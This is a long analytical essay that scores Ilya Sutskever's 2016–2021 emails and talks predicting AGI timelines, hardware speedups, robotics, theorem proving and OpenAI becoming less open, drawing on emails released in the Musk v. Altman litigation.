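# Ilya Sutskever's predictions about AGI and scaling at OpenAI, 2016–2021, and how they turned out

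## Where the predictions are recorded, how to score them, and the 2016 email on becoming less open

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company OpenAI in December 2015 and led its research for most of the following eight years. He became known in 2012 for AlexNet, an image-recognition program he built at the University of Toronto with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, which won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Google hired all three in 2013, and Sutskever worked there until he left for OpenAI. Between 2016 and 2021, in private emails and on stage, he made predictions about when artificial general intelligence might arrive, what would produce it, and how much of its work OpenAI should share. Most of them can now be checked.

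AlexNet was a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers that its makers tune on data. Deep learning means training large neural networks. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or GPT-3, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and scaling means improving a system mainly by increasing its size, data and training compute.

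Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to pin down, because people use the term for anything from a program that converses well to a machine that outthinks everyone. The definition used here comes from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that only plays one game better than any person falls far short of this, and so does one that needs a human to steer it through every job. In his early emails, Sutskever usually wrote just "AI" for what OpenAI was trying to build, but it is clear from the context that he meant something at or above human level.

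### How the emails became public

Sutskever's private predictions became public through a legal dispute between two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million and left its board in 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, accusing them of putting profit ahead of the founding mission. Five days later OpenAI (2024) replied with a blog post based on old emails. Musk withdrew that suit in June, filed a new one in federal court in August, and attached a large batch of correspondence to a filing in November. On 13 December OpenAI (2024) published a second post, which includes a July 2017 message from Sutskever with dated forecasts of AGI. A reader of the court papers then merged both sides' releases into one chronological file, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. More correspondence came out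 at the trial in spring 2026, including founding emails from 2015, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

The trial ended without a ruling on who had been right about OpenAI's mission or what the founders had promised on openness. Two claims reached the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would go to the Ninth Circuit,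 the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he would struggle there because the date by which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. No appeal ruling seems to have followed by early December 2026.

The litigation affected the record because each side published what helped it. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) described OpenAI as using Musk's own messages to show that he had favoured a for-profit company and had wanted it to raise billions. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* said of the December release that it was "pretty clear" what OpenAI was trying to do. Some of the December emails, including the July 2017 message, also have whole lines blacked out.

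In the body of its March post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's 2016 remark that it was fine "to not share the science" but replaced the words that followed with an ellipsis. Those words concern recruitment and make the remark look much more tactical. Sutskever was one of the post's listed authors.

So the public emails lean towards money, control and openness, the subjects in dispute. Most of the emails with forecasts went to Musk, OpenAI's best-known donor, and some set out what OpenAI could achieve alongside a request for more hardware. A researcher writing to a funder has some reason to sound hopeful. Nobody can work out from these emails how often Sutskever was right overall, because nobody outside the case knows what he predicted in the messages that stayed private. But the lawyers did not choose emails for the accuracy of their forecasts, and individual predictions with dates can still be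 checked.

### Scoring rules

The first step in scoring each claim is to record its exact wording, date, speaker and audience, along with any deadline or condition attached (such as "given the right algorithm"). Identifying the speaker takes care because several of the OpenAI emails use "we", and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, often wrote on behalf of the group. The verb also matters, because a claim that something *could* happen within five years is weak and is not refuted if it doesn't happen in that time.

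Each claim then gets one of five verdicts:

- *Right on time*: the event happened by the deadline, or when the stated condition came true.
- *Right but late*: it happened after the deadline.
- *Wrong*: the deadline passed without the event, or events have ruled the claim out.
- *Still open*: the deadline lies ahead, or there was none and the matter is unsettled.
- *Too vague to score*: reasonable people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the claim came true.

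A good example of the last kind is Sutskever's prediction to Musk, in an email of 19 February 2016, that OpenAI would achieve "a conventionally significant result" within six to nine months. That April, OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for testing AI systems on games and simple control problems, and many researchers used it. People would disagree about whether a toolkit counts as a significant result.

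If a claim gives a number of years, its score can include a delay ratio, which is the time the event actually took divided by the time predicted. If a forecaster allows three years and the event takes nine, the ratio is 3; a ratio of 1 means the event happened on time. If the event has not happened yet, the ratio has only a lower limit, which rises as time passes. For a two-year forecast still unfulfilled after eight years, the ratio is at least 4. A forecast that gives a range of years has two ratios, one for each end.

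Professional forecasters usually use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score favors forecasters whose 90% predictions come true nine times in ten, and it penalizes misplaced confidence heavily.

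The Brier score cannot be used on claims made without probabilities, as Sutskever's mostly were. If someone assigns numbers to his verbs, the score depends on the numbers they choose. For example, if he wrote that something "will" happen and it did, reading "will" as 95% gives a score of 0.0025, while reading it as 70% gives 0.09, which is thirty-six times worse. Musk was more willing to give figures. In the message that Sutskever was answering on 19 February, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years and might stay under 50%. Sutskever's reply listed the problems still to solve but gave no odds of solving any of them.

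### The email of 2 January 2016

His earliest claim about OpenAI's future is a convenient first case because it is conditional, has no deadline, and can be checked against many later events.

OpenAI's founders had been telling interviewers that they would share their work widely so that no single company or government would own the technology. When OpenAI was three weeks old, a correspondent whose name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* wrote to congratulate Musk on a rocket landing and to warn him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might make the world less safe. The correspondent cited a recent blog essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), for the argument.

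Alexander begins with a parable based on H. G. Wells's 1914 prediction of atomic bombs. A group of wealthy people take Wells seriously and fear above all that one country will get the bomb first and rule everyone else. They fund the research themselves, find a bomb that anybody can build from car parts, and post the instructions to every household, so nobody has a monopoly any more. But the bomb tends to blow up half the planet if the builder makes a mistake, and somebody soon does.

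Alexander's argument in the parable depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly the human level. If progress is slow and the systems are easy to control, many people will have comparable machines and can keep one another in check, as OpenAI's founders hoped openness would allow. If there is a hard takeoff, meaning a very quick jump from about human level to far beyond it, the first system to get there matters enormously. Making that system safe takes extra time, so if a careful team and a careless team work from the same published designs, the careless one will probably finish first. Alexander therefore sees openness as protecting against monopoly while exposing everyone to the least cautious developer.

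Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly restated the case that, given a hard takeoff and safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He then wrote that as the company got closer to its goal, it would "make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, which did not require sharing the science. In brackets he added that sharing everything was nonetheless right "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied five minutes later with only "Yup".

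Sutskever's reasoning has a gap because the danger he describes depends on two conditions that he doesn't argue for, yet he states his conclusion unconditionally. The email doesn't show whether he thought a hard takeoff was likely or just serious enough to plan for.

Others writing about the question in 2016 reached different conclusions. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied directly to Alexander and defended open source AI. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects, and thought the amount of computing behind the first human-level system would affect the speed of any takeoff. Hardware also matters in Sutskever's sentence, because his unscrupulous builder needs a great deal of it. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished several kinds of openness, including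 openness about source code, science and safety techniques. Bostrom judged that sharing safety work looked good on most views, while sharing code and science could make a race closer near the end. The distinction is useful for scoring because a company can stop sharing one of these and continue sharing another.

Others at OpenAI also considered limits on what it should release. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman drafted a reply for Musk's approval. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk thought the reply sounded good. Brockman did not mention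 recruitment, which Sutskever had given as his reason for sharing research in the meantime.

Two years later, OpenAI stated this expectation publicly in its Charter. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

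### What OpenAI released and withheld

OpenAI took its first visible step toward becoming less open on 14 February 2019, a little over three years after the email. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and published the paper with only a small version of the model. It withheld the largest version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers complained at the time that the danger was overblown. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. By then, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The decision delayed the full model's release by less than nine months, but it set a precedent.

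OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in a long paper in May 2020 but did not let outsiders download the model. In June it opened a commercial interface through which approved customers could send text and get text back, and in September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld the science behind GPT-4 as well. Its technical report contained about a hundred pages of test scores and safety work but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. James Vincent of The Verge asked Sutskever about this the next day. Sutskever said of the earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong", and argued that it made no sense to open-source something that would one day be extremely powerful. He expected this to be obvious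 to everybody within a few years.

It has not become obvious to everybody, including OpenAI. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model for anyone to download, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In October it released versions of the same two models with further training to classify harmful content. OpenAI had not stopped open releases entirely before gpt-oss, since it gave away Whisper, a good speech-recognition model, in 2022. But its strongest models have remained available only through an interface, and it did not release the training data for gpt-oss. In 2026 Altman published new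 company principles, which allow for periods when OpenAI might "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interpreted this as reserving a right to restrict access.

The email correctly predicted what OpenAI would do, and the change came on time. It tied reduced openness to the company getting closer to its goal, and over seven years each more capable flagship model came with less disclosure than the one before. The path was uneven, and the open weights of 2025 are a partial reversal that Sutskever did not foresee. The prediction has no delay ratio because "short and possibly medium term" is not a number. Whether it really did "make sense" to become less open is a policy judgement, and that half of the claim is too vague to score.

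### Was it a prediction at all, and was safety the reason?

Sutskever helped decide what OpenAI published. He co-authored the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, and in November 2015 Altman planned to put him on the board. OpenAI did become less open, as Sutskever's 2016 email said it would, but because he had a say in that outcome, the email looks more like a statement of a plan than a forecast.

This objection is mostly correct, and it should considerably reduce the credit Sutskever gets. The email is weak evidence of his ability to foresee events he did not control, such as the date of AGI. He still deserves some credit, because plans in this circle failed quite often. The founders announced a $1 billion funding commitment in 2015, but by OpenAI's own account the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The plan to become less open had to survive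 Musk's departure, a change of corporate structure and a research culture in which good people expect to publish. Meta, with similar talent and more money, took the opposite approach in 2023 and let people download its Llama models.

The other doubt is whether OpenAI became less open for commercial reasons. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, told the jury that after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety and "enriched investors and insiders", as Michigan Public reported. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of OpenAI's tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. OpenAI replied that the wording had changed to serve the same goal. Some of the best evidence for a commercial motive comes from OpenAI itself. When it launched the GPT-3 interface in 2020, the first reason it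 listed for not open-sourcing the model was that sales would help pay for research, and the third was control over misuse. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that safety was not yet as salient a reason for being less open as competition, though he expected that to change. Google, which had made no founding promise of openness, also began holding back research papers that year, according to The Washington Post.

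The case for the safety account rests largely on dates. Sutskever gave his safety reason in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product, no investors and no Microsoft deal, so he cannot have invented it to cover a business decision made years later. The GPT-2 delay also fits this account fairly well, since OpenAI was not selling the model and released it in full after the feared misuse failed to appear. However, OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a month after the announcement, which slightly weakens this evidence. The commercial account fits GPT-4 better, because knowing the model's size would clearly help a rival, while it is hard to see how it would help a spammer. A defender could reply, with Bostrom, that helping rivals tightens the race and is therefore a safety problem too, but the same argument would justify almost any trade secret.

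The open-weight release of 2025 is consistent with both safety and commercial motives. As a company worried about safety would, OpenAI first trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and reported that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. It also released the models just as free Chinese models were winning over developers. Both motives were probably present throughout, with the commercial one becoming more important after 2020. In the 2016 email, Sutskever correctly predicted that OpenAI would become less open, but the reason he gave was at best half right.

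## The 2017 and 2018 emails: dated forecasts of AGI, hardware, robots and theorems

On 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". It contains an argument about hardware, four forecasts for the next three years and a rough date for AGI. He had little control over most of the outcomes, so these predictions are a much better test of his foresight than the openness email.

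### From faster chips to AGI

In the text OpenAI published, Sutskever began by observing that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He called this a fact about human psychology more than about AI. If an experiment runs longer, researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads, and if it finishes sooner, they use a bigger model. AlexNet, for example, had trained for five to six days.

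Hardware therefore limits what researchers can find. If a discovery needs a year of computing on today's chips, nobody will make it until faster machines bring the time down to about a week. Sutskever compared this to physics, where no amount of cleverness helps if the particle accelerator is too small. A month earlier he had told Musk that engineers had recently learned to join hundreds of processors together on one experiment, which could then be about a hundred times bigger and take the same time. Before that, a big cluster only let a company run many small experiments at once, so a university lab could keep up with Google. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the graphics chips that train neural networks, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000.

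He then predicted that deep learning hardware would speed up "10x each year for the next four to five years", because companies were building highly parallel chips for neural networks. Compounded, that is a speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

Finally, he expected researchers to find the missing ideas. He wanted systems that could use one skill to learn another (counting, then multiplication, then word problems), were curious, looked for deep causes as a scientist does, and adapted to unfamiliar situations. He wrote that, given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".

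That last step is the weakest. The history he relied on includes only successes, so it leaves out any problem where the hardware was good enough but nobody had the right idea. The seven-to-ten-day rule has not held up well either. Meta reported on a 54-day stretch of training for its largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model for nearly two months. But researchers still test ideas in short runs, so he may have been right about the psychology.

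He was right that some of the missing ideas would be found. Language models now routinely solve word problems, and the design behind them, the transformer, was already public. Google researchers had posted it on 12 June 2017, the same day Sutskever sent Musk the update about clusters, but he didn't mention it in either email.

### How much faster the chips became

Nvidia's V100, announced in May 2017, could do at most 125 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The A100 of 2020 reached 312 trillion and the H100 of 2022 about 990 trillion. So the leading chip became about 8 times faster in five years, while the forecast was 100,000 times. The gain is about 47 times if measured from the older P100, which many laboratories were still using in July 2017.

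Sutskever also wanted exclusive access to a design from Cerebras, a start-up that later built a chip the size of a dinner plate. The 2024 version's claimed peak performance is about a thousand times the V100's, but it took seven years and the chip is far larger than an ordinary one. The hardware forecast was wrong. Epoch AI, which tracks computing trends, has estimated that leading AI chips improve by roughly 40% a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold speedup takes about 27 years.

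The total compute in the largest training runs has grown much faster than chip speed, because companies can buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year since 2010, which compounds to between 250 and 3,000 times over four to five years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found even faster growth between 2012 and 2018, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing more than tenfold a year. Sutskever's figure therefore fairly described how the biggest experiments had been growing, but he expected this growth to come from faster chips, and much of it came from spending more money.

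### Four forecasts for July 2020

Sutskever wrote that four things "should" happen within three years, which is a bit weaker than "will".

| Forecast for July 2020 | State in mid-2020 | First came true | Delay ratio | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | A robot hand solved the hardest Rubik's cube scrambles one time in five | Not yet | At least 3.1 | Robots handle some jobs well, but not general physical work | Wrong |
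| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No learning system had done so | January 2026 (lenient) or May 2026 (strict) | 2.8 to 3.0 | AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Right but late |
| AIs consistently win programming contests | No AI was competitive | July 2026 | 3.0 | AI beats the best humans | Right but late |
| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | Good short conversations; no accepted pass | Chatbots: 2020 to 2022, depending on the standard | 1.0 to 1.8 for the chatbots | Chatbots are everywhere, and one has passed a five-minute test | Chatbots too vague to score; no Turing pass, right on time |

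**Theorems.** Sutskever's theorem forecast was presumably about programs that learn from data. Read very loosely, it had already come true in the 1990s, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. That program searched according to rules McCune had written and learned nothing from data. In September 2020, two months after his deadline, Sutskever and Stanislas Polu published GPT-f, a language model that found new, shorter proofs of known results.

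The earliest plausible date is 4 January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved a version of problem 728 from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", The Decoder reported. It also reported that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1% to 2% at the time, mostly on the easier problems. Some of the solutions that followed in early 2026 were at the level of a hard homework exercise.

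A result from 20 May 2026 is much harder to dismiss. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model built arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to help with this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

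The Erdős result was a disproof, whereas Sutskever had forecast a proof, but a proof followed later that year. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Because Alpöge took part, this is a weaker example of AI working alone than the Erdős result, but a much stronger one of how far AI mathematics has come.

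**Programming contests.** AI went from average to better than nearly all human contestants in about two years. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A year later, only five of the 330 human contestants beat it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the September 2025 world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's entry solved 10, including one that no university team solved.

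The word "consistently" in this forecast sets a high standard, which the 2025 results did not meet. That summer a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in one of the two divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, and the model was not good enough to enter the other. In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both. In the algorithm division it was stuck on two problems for hours but eventually solved all five, scoring 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. A month later, according to Ginsburg's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), a different system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the school olympiad's problems under the contestants'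 time limits. The top human scored 498.27.

**Chatbots.** In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena. Human raters judged its replies sensible and specific 79% of the time, compared with 86% for people's replies. Whether that counts as "convincing" is subjective. Many people would say no chatbot was convincing until ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

The other half of the forecast was clearly right. The organisers of a 2014 event had announced that a program posing as a teenager passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges, but few researchers accepted the result. In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported the first rigorous pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was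 instructed to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A longer test would be harder. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on one with two-hour interviews.

Robotics was his worst three-year forecast. OpenAI had disbanded its own robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a shortage of data, an obstacle Sutskever left out of his argument about hardware. Nobody had a record of manual tasks comparable to the plentiful text online.

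Robots have since improved a lot. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed one tidying kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. The winning entry in that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest of fifty simulated household tasks, scored about 26% of the maximum. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot had not learned. This progress falls short of "completely solved", which would include plumbing and nursing as well as warehouse work.

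### The AGI window

Sutskever's AGI forecast had two stages. "In as little as four years" (by about mid-2021), an overnight experiment could use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". Finding that algorithm would then take another two to four years of experiments in a simulation where AI systems compete. Together, these stages put AGI between about mid-2023 and mid-2025.

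"In as little as" makes 2021 the early end of a range, and "an actual chance" could mean 5%. He was firmer about the algorithm, writing that finding it "will actually happen", but the two to four years start only when researchers have the compute. Because the chips fell far short of his forecast, that period arguably started late or has not started at all. But he predicted the hardware too, so the delay doesn't excuse his forecast as a whole.

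Some serious people think AGI had arrived by late 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models were already general because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks, and that later generations would see their flaws as those of an early version. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued similarly in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor a body, and that we don't require either of people.

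Others set a higher bar. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities and gave GPT-5 less than 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as people do was probably 5 to 20 years away. Models have improved a great deal in the year since those judgements.

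The disagreement is largely about how to define AGI, and the Charter defines it in terms of work. By that definition too, the evidence for AGI is considerable. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experienced professionals in about 71% of comparisons on tasks from 44 occupations. But these were mostly self-contained office tasks with clear instructions, and a job also involves working out what needs doing. Even after the rout in Tokyo, Understanding AI concluded that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". Much valuable work is also physical, and the robots cannot do most of it. By the Charter's standard, AGI had probably not arrived by December 2026, although the question is much closer if only work at a computer counts.

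The AGI forecast was therefore wrong as dated, with a delay ratio of at least 1.6 for the early end of the window and at least 1.2 for the late end. If AGI takes about three times the predicted wait, as the theorem and the contest wins did, it will arrive between 2035 and 2041, though two cases are not much to extrapolate from.

### Under $10 billion of hardware

In the same email Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware", but he did not give the reason. This was a very large sum for OpenAI at the time, since his immediate request was for 5,000 GPUs costing up to $12 million. The following month he and Brockman discussed a data centre they thought would cost $100 million by itself, according to notes by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

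Spending has since gone far beyond his figure. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into American data centres over four years. That November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. But much of that hardware will serve customers, and Sutskever was talking about the cost of building AGI. He also set no deadline, saying only "ultimately", and better algorithms or cheaper chips could still bring the cost down. His prediction is still open, but the figure looks much too low.

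### Deadlines of weeks and months

Sutskever's shortest-term forecasts were about OpenAI's own projects, which he should have known the most about. On 12 June 2017 he promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. The hand would learn in simulation through Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning method that treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever the robot actually did. On 20 July he reported that the hand could solve the cube in simulation and added, "Physical robot will do same in September".

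OpenAI missed both deadlines. In December 2018 Altman was still listing all three tricks as demonstrations for the coming quarter. OpenAI showed a physical hand solving the cube in October 2019, using a different training method. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 turns to undo, and 20% on the hardest scrambles, which take 26. A conventional program worked out which turns to make, and the neural network had learned only how to make them without dropping the cube. If that counts as solving the cube, both promises came true late, with delay ratios of about 4.7 for the six-month deadline and 11 for September. The hard part was moving from simulation to a real hand, because a real cube slips and sticks in ways that the simulated one did not.

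He did worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network misread them. On 12 July he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. Eight days later he reported that OpenAI had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. The problem is still unsolved in 2026, so the forecast was wrong, and its delay ratio is already at least 68. The best defended image classifiers still make many more mistakes under attack than people do, and language models have similar weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

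The ratios fall from 68 for a deadline of seven weeks to less than 2 for AGI, mostly because of arithmetic. An eight-year forecast made in 2017 cannot have a ratio above 1.2 by the end of 2026, however badly it eventually fails. The ratios are therefore weak evidence that Sutskever's long forecasts were better than his short ones. He also did much better that summer with a short forecast about the video game Dota 2.

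### Ten years, and what a letter to a funder can show

In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". The words are Brockman's, though people sometimes cite them as Sutskever's forecast. They appear under the heading "Fundraising", next to remarks about donors' and investors' appetite, and are a claim about the two men's ability to persuade. Read as a forecast, they mean only that AGI *could* come by January 2028, so the forecast is still open.

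Sutskever's email of July 2017 was also partly a request for money. After the forecasts, he listed what OpenAI needed, including more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and named funding as the biggest thing outside the company's direct control. Two months later, he and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they "did not speak our full truth" in negotiations over a new company, because they were afraid of losing the two men as partners. The admission was about who would control AGI, and nothing in it suggests that they had invented dates, but it shows that Sutskever could withhold his full views from Musk when the relationship was at stake.

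Other details suggest that the emails were at least partly sincere. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI was "not where we want to be" on teaching systems new games quickly, and that opponents could beat its Dota program by playing strangely. He also set deadlines of a few weeks for projects that Musk was following closely, which would have been risky if he didn't believe them. He probably expected the robot to solve the cube that September.

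The emails are decent evidence that Sutskever thought AGI might be less than a decade away, but they don't reliably show how likely he thought it was. His statements to audiences who weren't being asked for money are a useful check on the emails.

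## The 2018 talks: the public case for near-term AGI and the evidence from Dota 2

In 2018 Sutskever made much of the same case in public, to engineers and students rather than OpenAI's funders. The fullest version was a keynote on 9 November at AI Frontiers, a California conference for people who build AI systems. He wanted to persuade the audience that near-term AGI, "while highly uncertain", was a serious possibility and that they should start work on its risks.

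### Barriers that fell

His main argument, as Synced's *OpenAI Founder* reported, was that deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers". The error rate on ImageNet fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. The best English-to-French translation score rose from 37 BLEU in 2014 to 45 in 2018. BLEU rates a program's translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches that of human translators. Programs could also generate convincing images, and others had beaten professionals at Go and Dota 2.

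Finally, he pointed out that the compute behind the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, or about eightfold a year. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which also found the 3.4-month doubling time. AlphaGo Zero was a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. Most of the increase came from using more chips, although Synced described it as an increase in chip power.

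OpenAI based the trend on well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend leaves out breakthroughs that used less. An appendix lists several of these, including the transformer, whose original version needed only about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet. The trend is therefore little help in predicting when the next important idea will turn up.

Sutskever acknowledged that researchers still had problems with reasoning, abstraction, robustness and unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data). He did not guarantee that AGI would come soon, but he thought that a method with this record, and with much more compute on the way, might well overcome these problems too.

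Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was the best-known critic of this view. In *Deep Learning* (January 2018), he argued that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own and that people should treat it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, his objections were that deep learning needs too much data, copes badly with hierarchical structure and open-ended inference, and cannot tell causes from correlations. He recommended hybrid systems that also manipulate symbols according to rules.

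Marcus's objection is still open, though some items on his list have held up better than others. Language models now handle nested sentences and open-ended questions far better than any system of 2018 did. But they still learn from much more data than people need, and Sutskever himself came to stress a related weakness, saying in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Marcus could also point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024. It pairs a neural network with the rule-based proof checker Lean, which looks a bit like the hybrid he recommended.

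### From past success to AGI soon

The keynote's examples show one method working on many tasks, but AGI requires one system that can do many tasks. The networks that recognised dogs, translated sentences and played Go were separate, and none could do another's task. Sutskever's best reply came a few months later, when he told the podcaster Byron Reese in *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever* that the same learning algorithm was behind the progress in vision, speech, games and language, which suggested "some very deep generality". This was a reasonable inference, and single models that handle text, images and code have since largely confirmed it.

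A more serious problem is that he chose the barriers after deep learning had overcome them. A fair test would start with a list of hard problems from 2012 and count how many deep learning had solved by 2018. That list would have included household robots and programs that can hold a conversation, and progress on both was poor.

He used similar reasoning that autumn at NTECH, an internal conference at the chip maker NVIDIA. Martin reported in *Reinforcement Learning 'Really Works' for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says* that Sutskever praised Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, a book about experts who had wrongly dismissed aeroplanes and space travel. In one example, the Americans decided a 200-ton rocket was too big to build, "so the Russians went on and built a 200-ton rocket". Such stories are a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but they don't show how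 often the sceptics were right.

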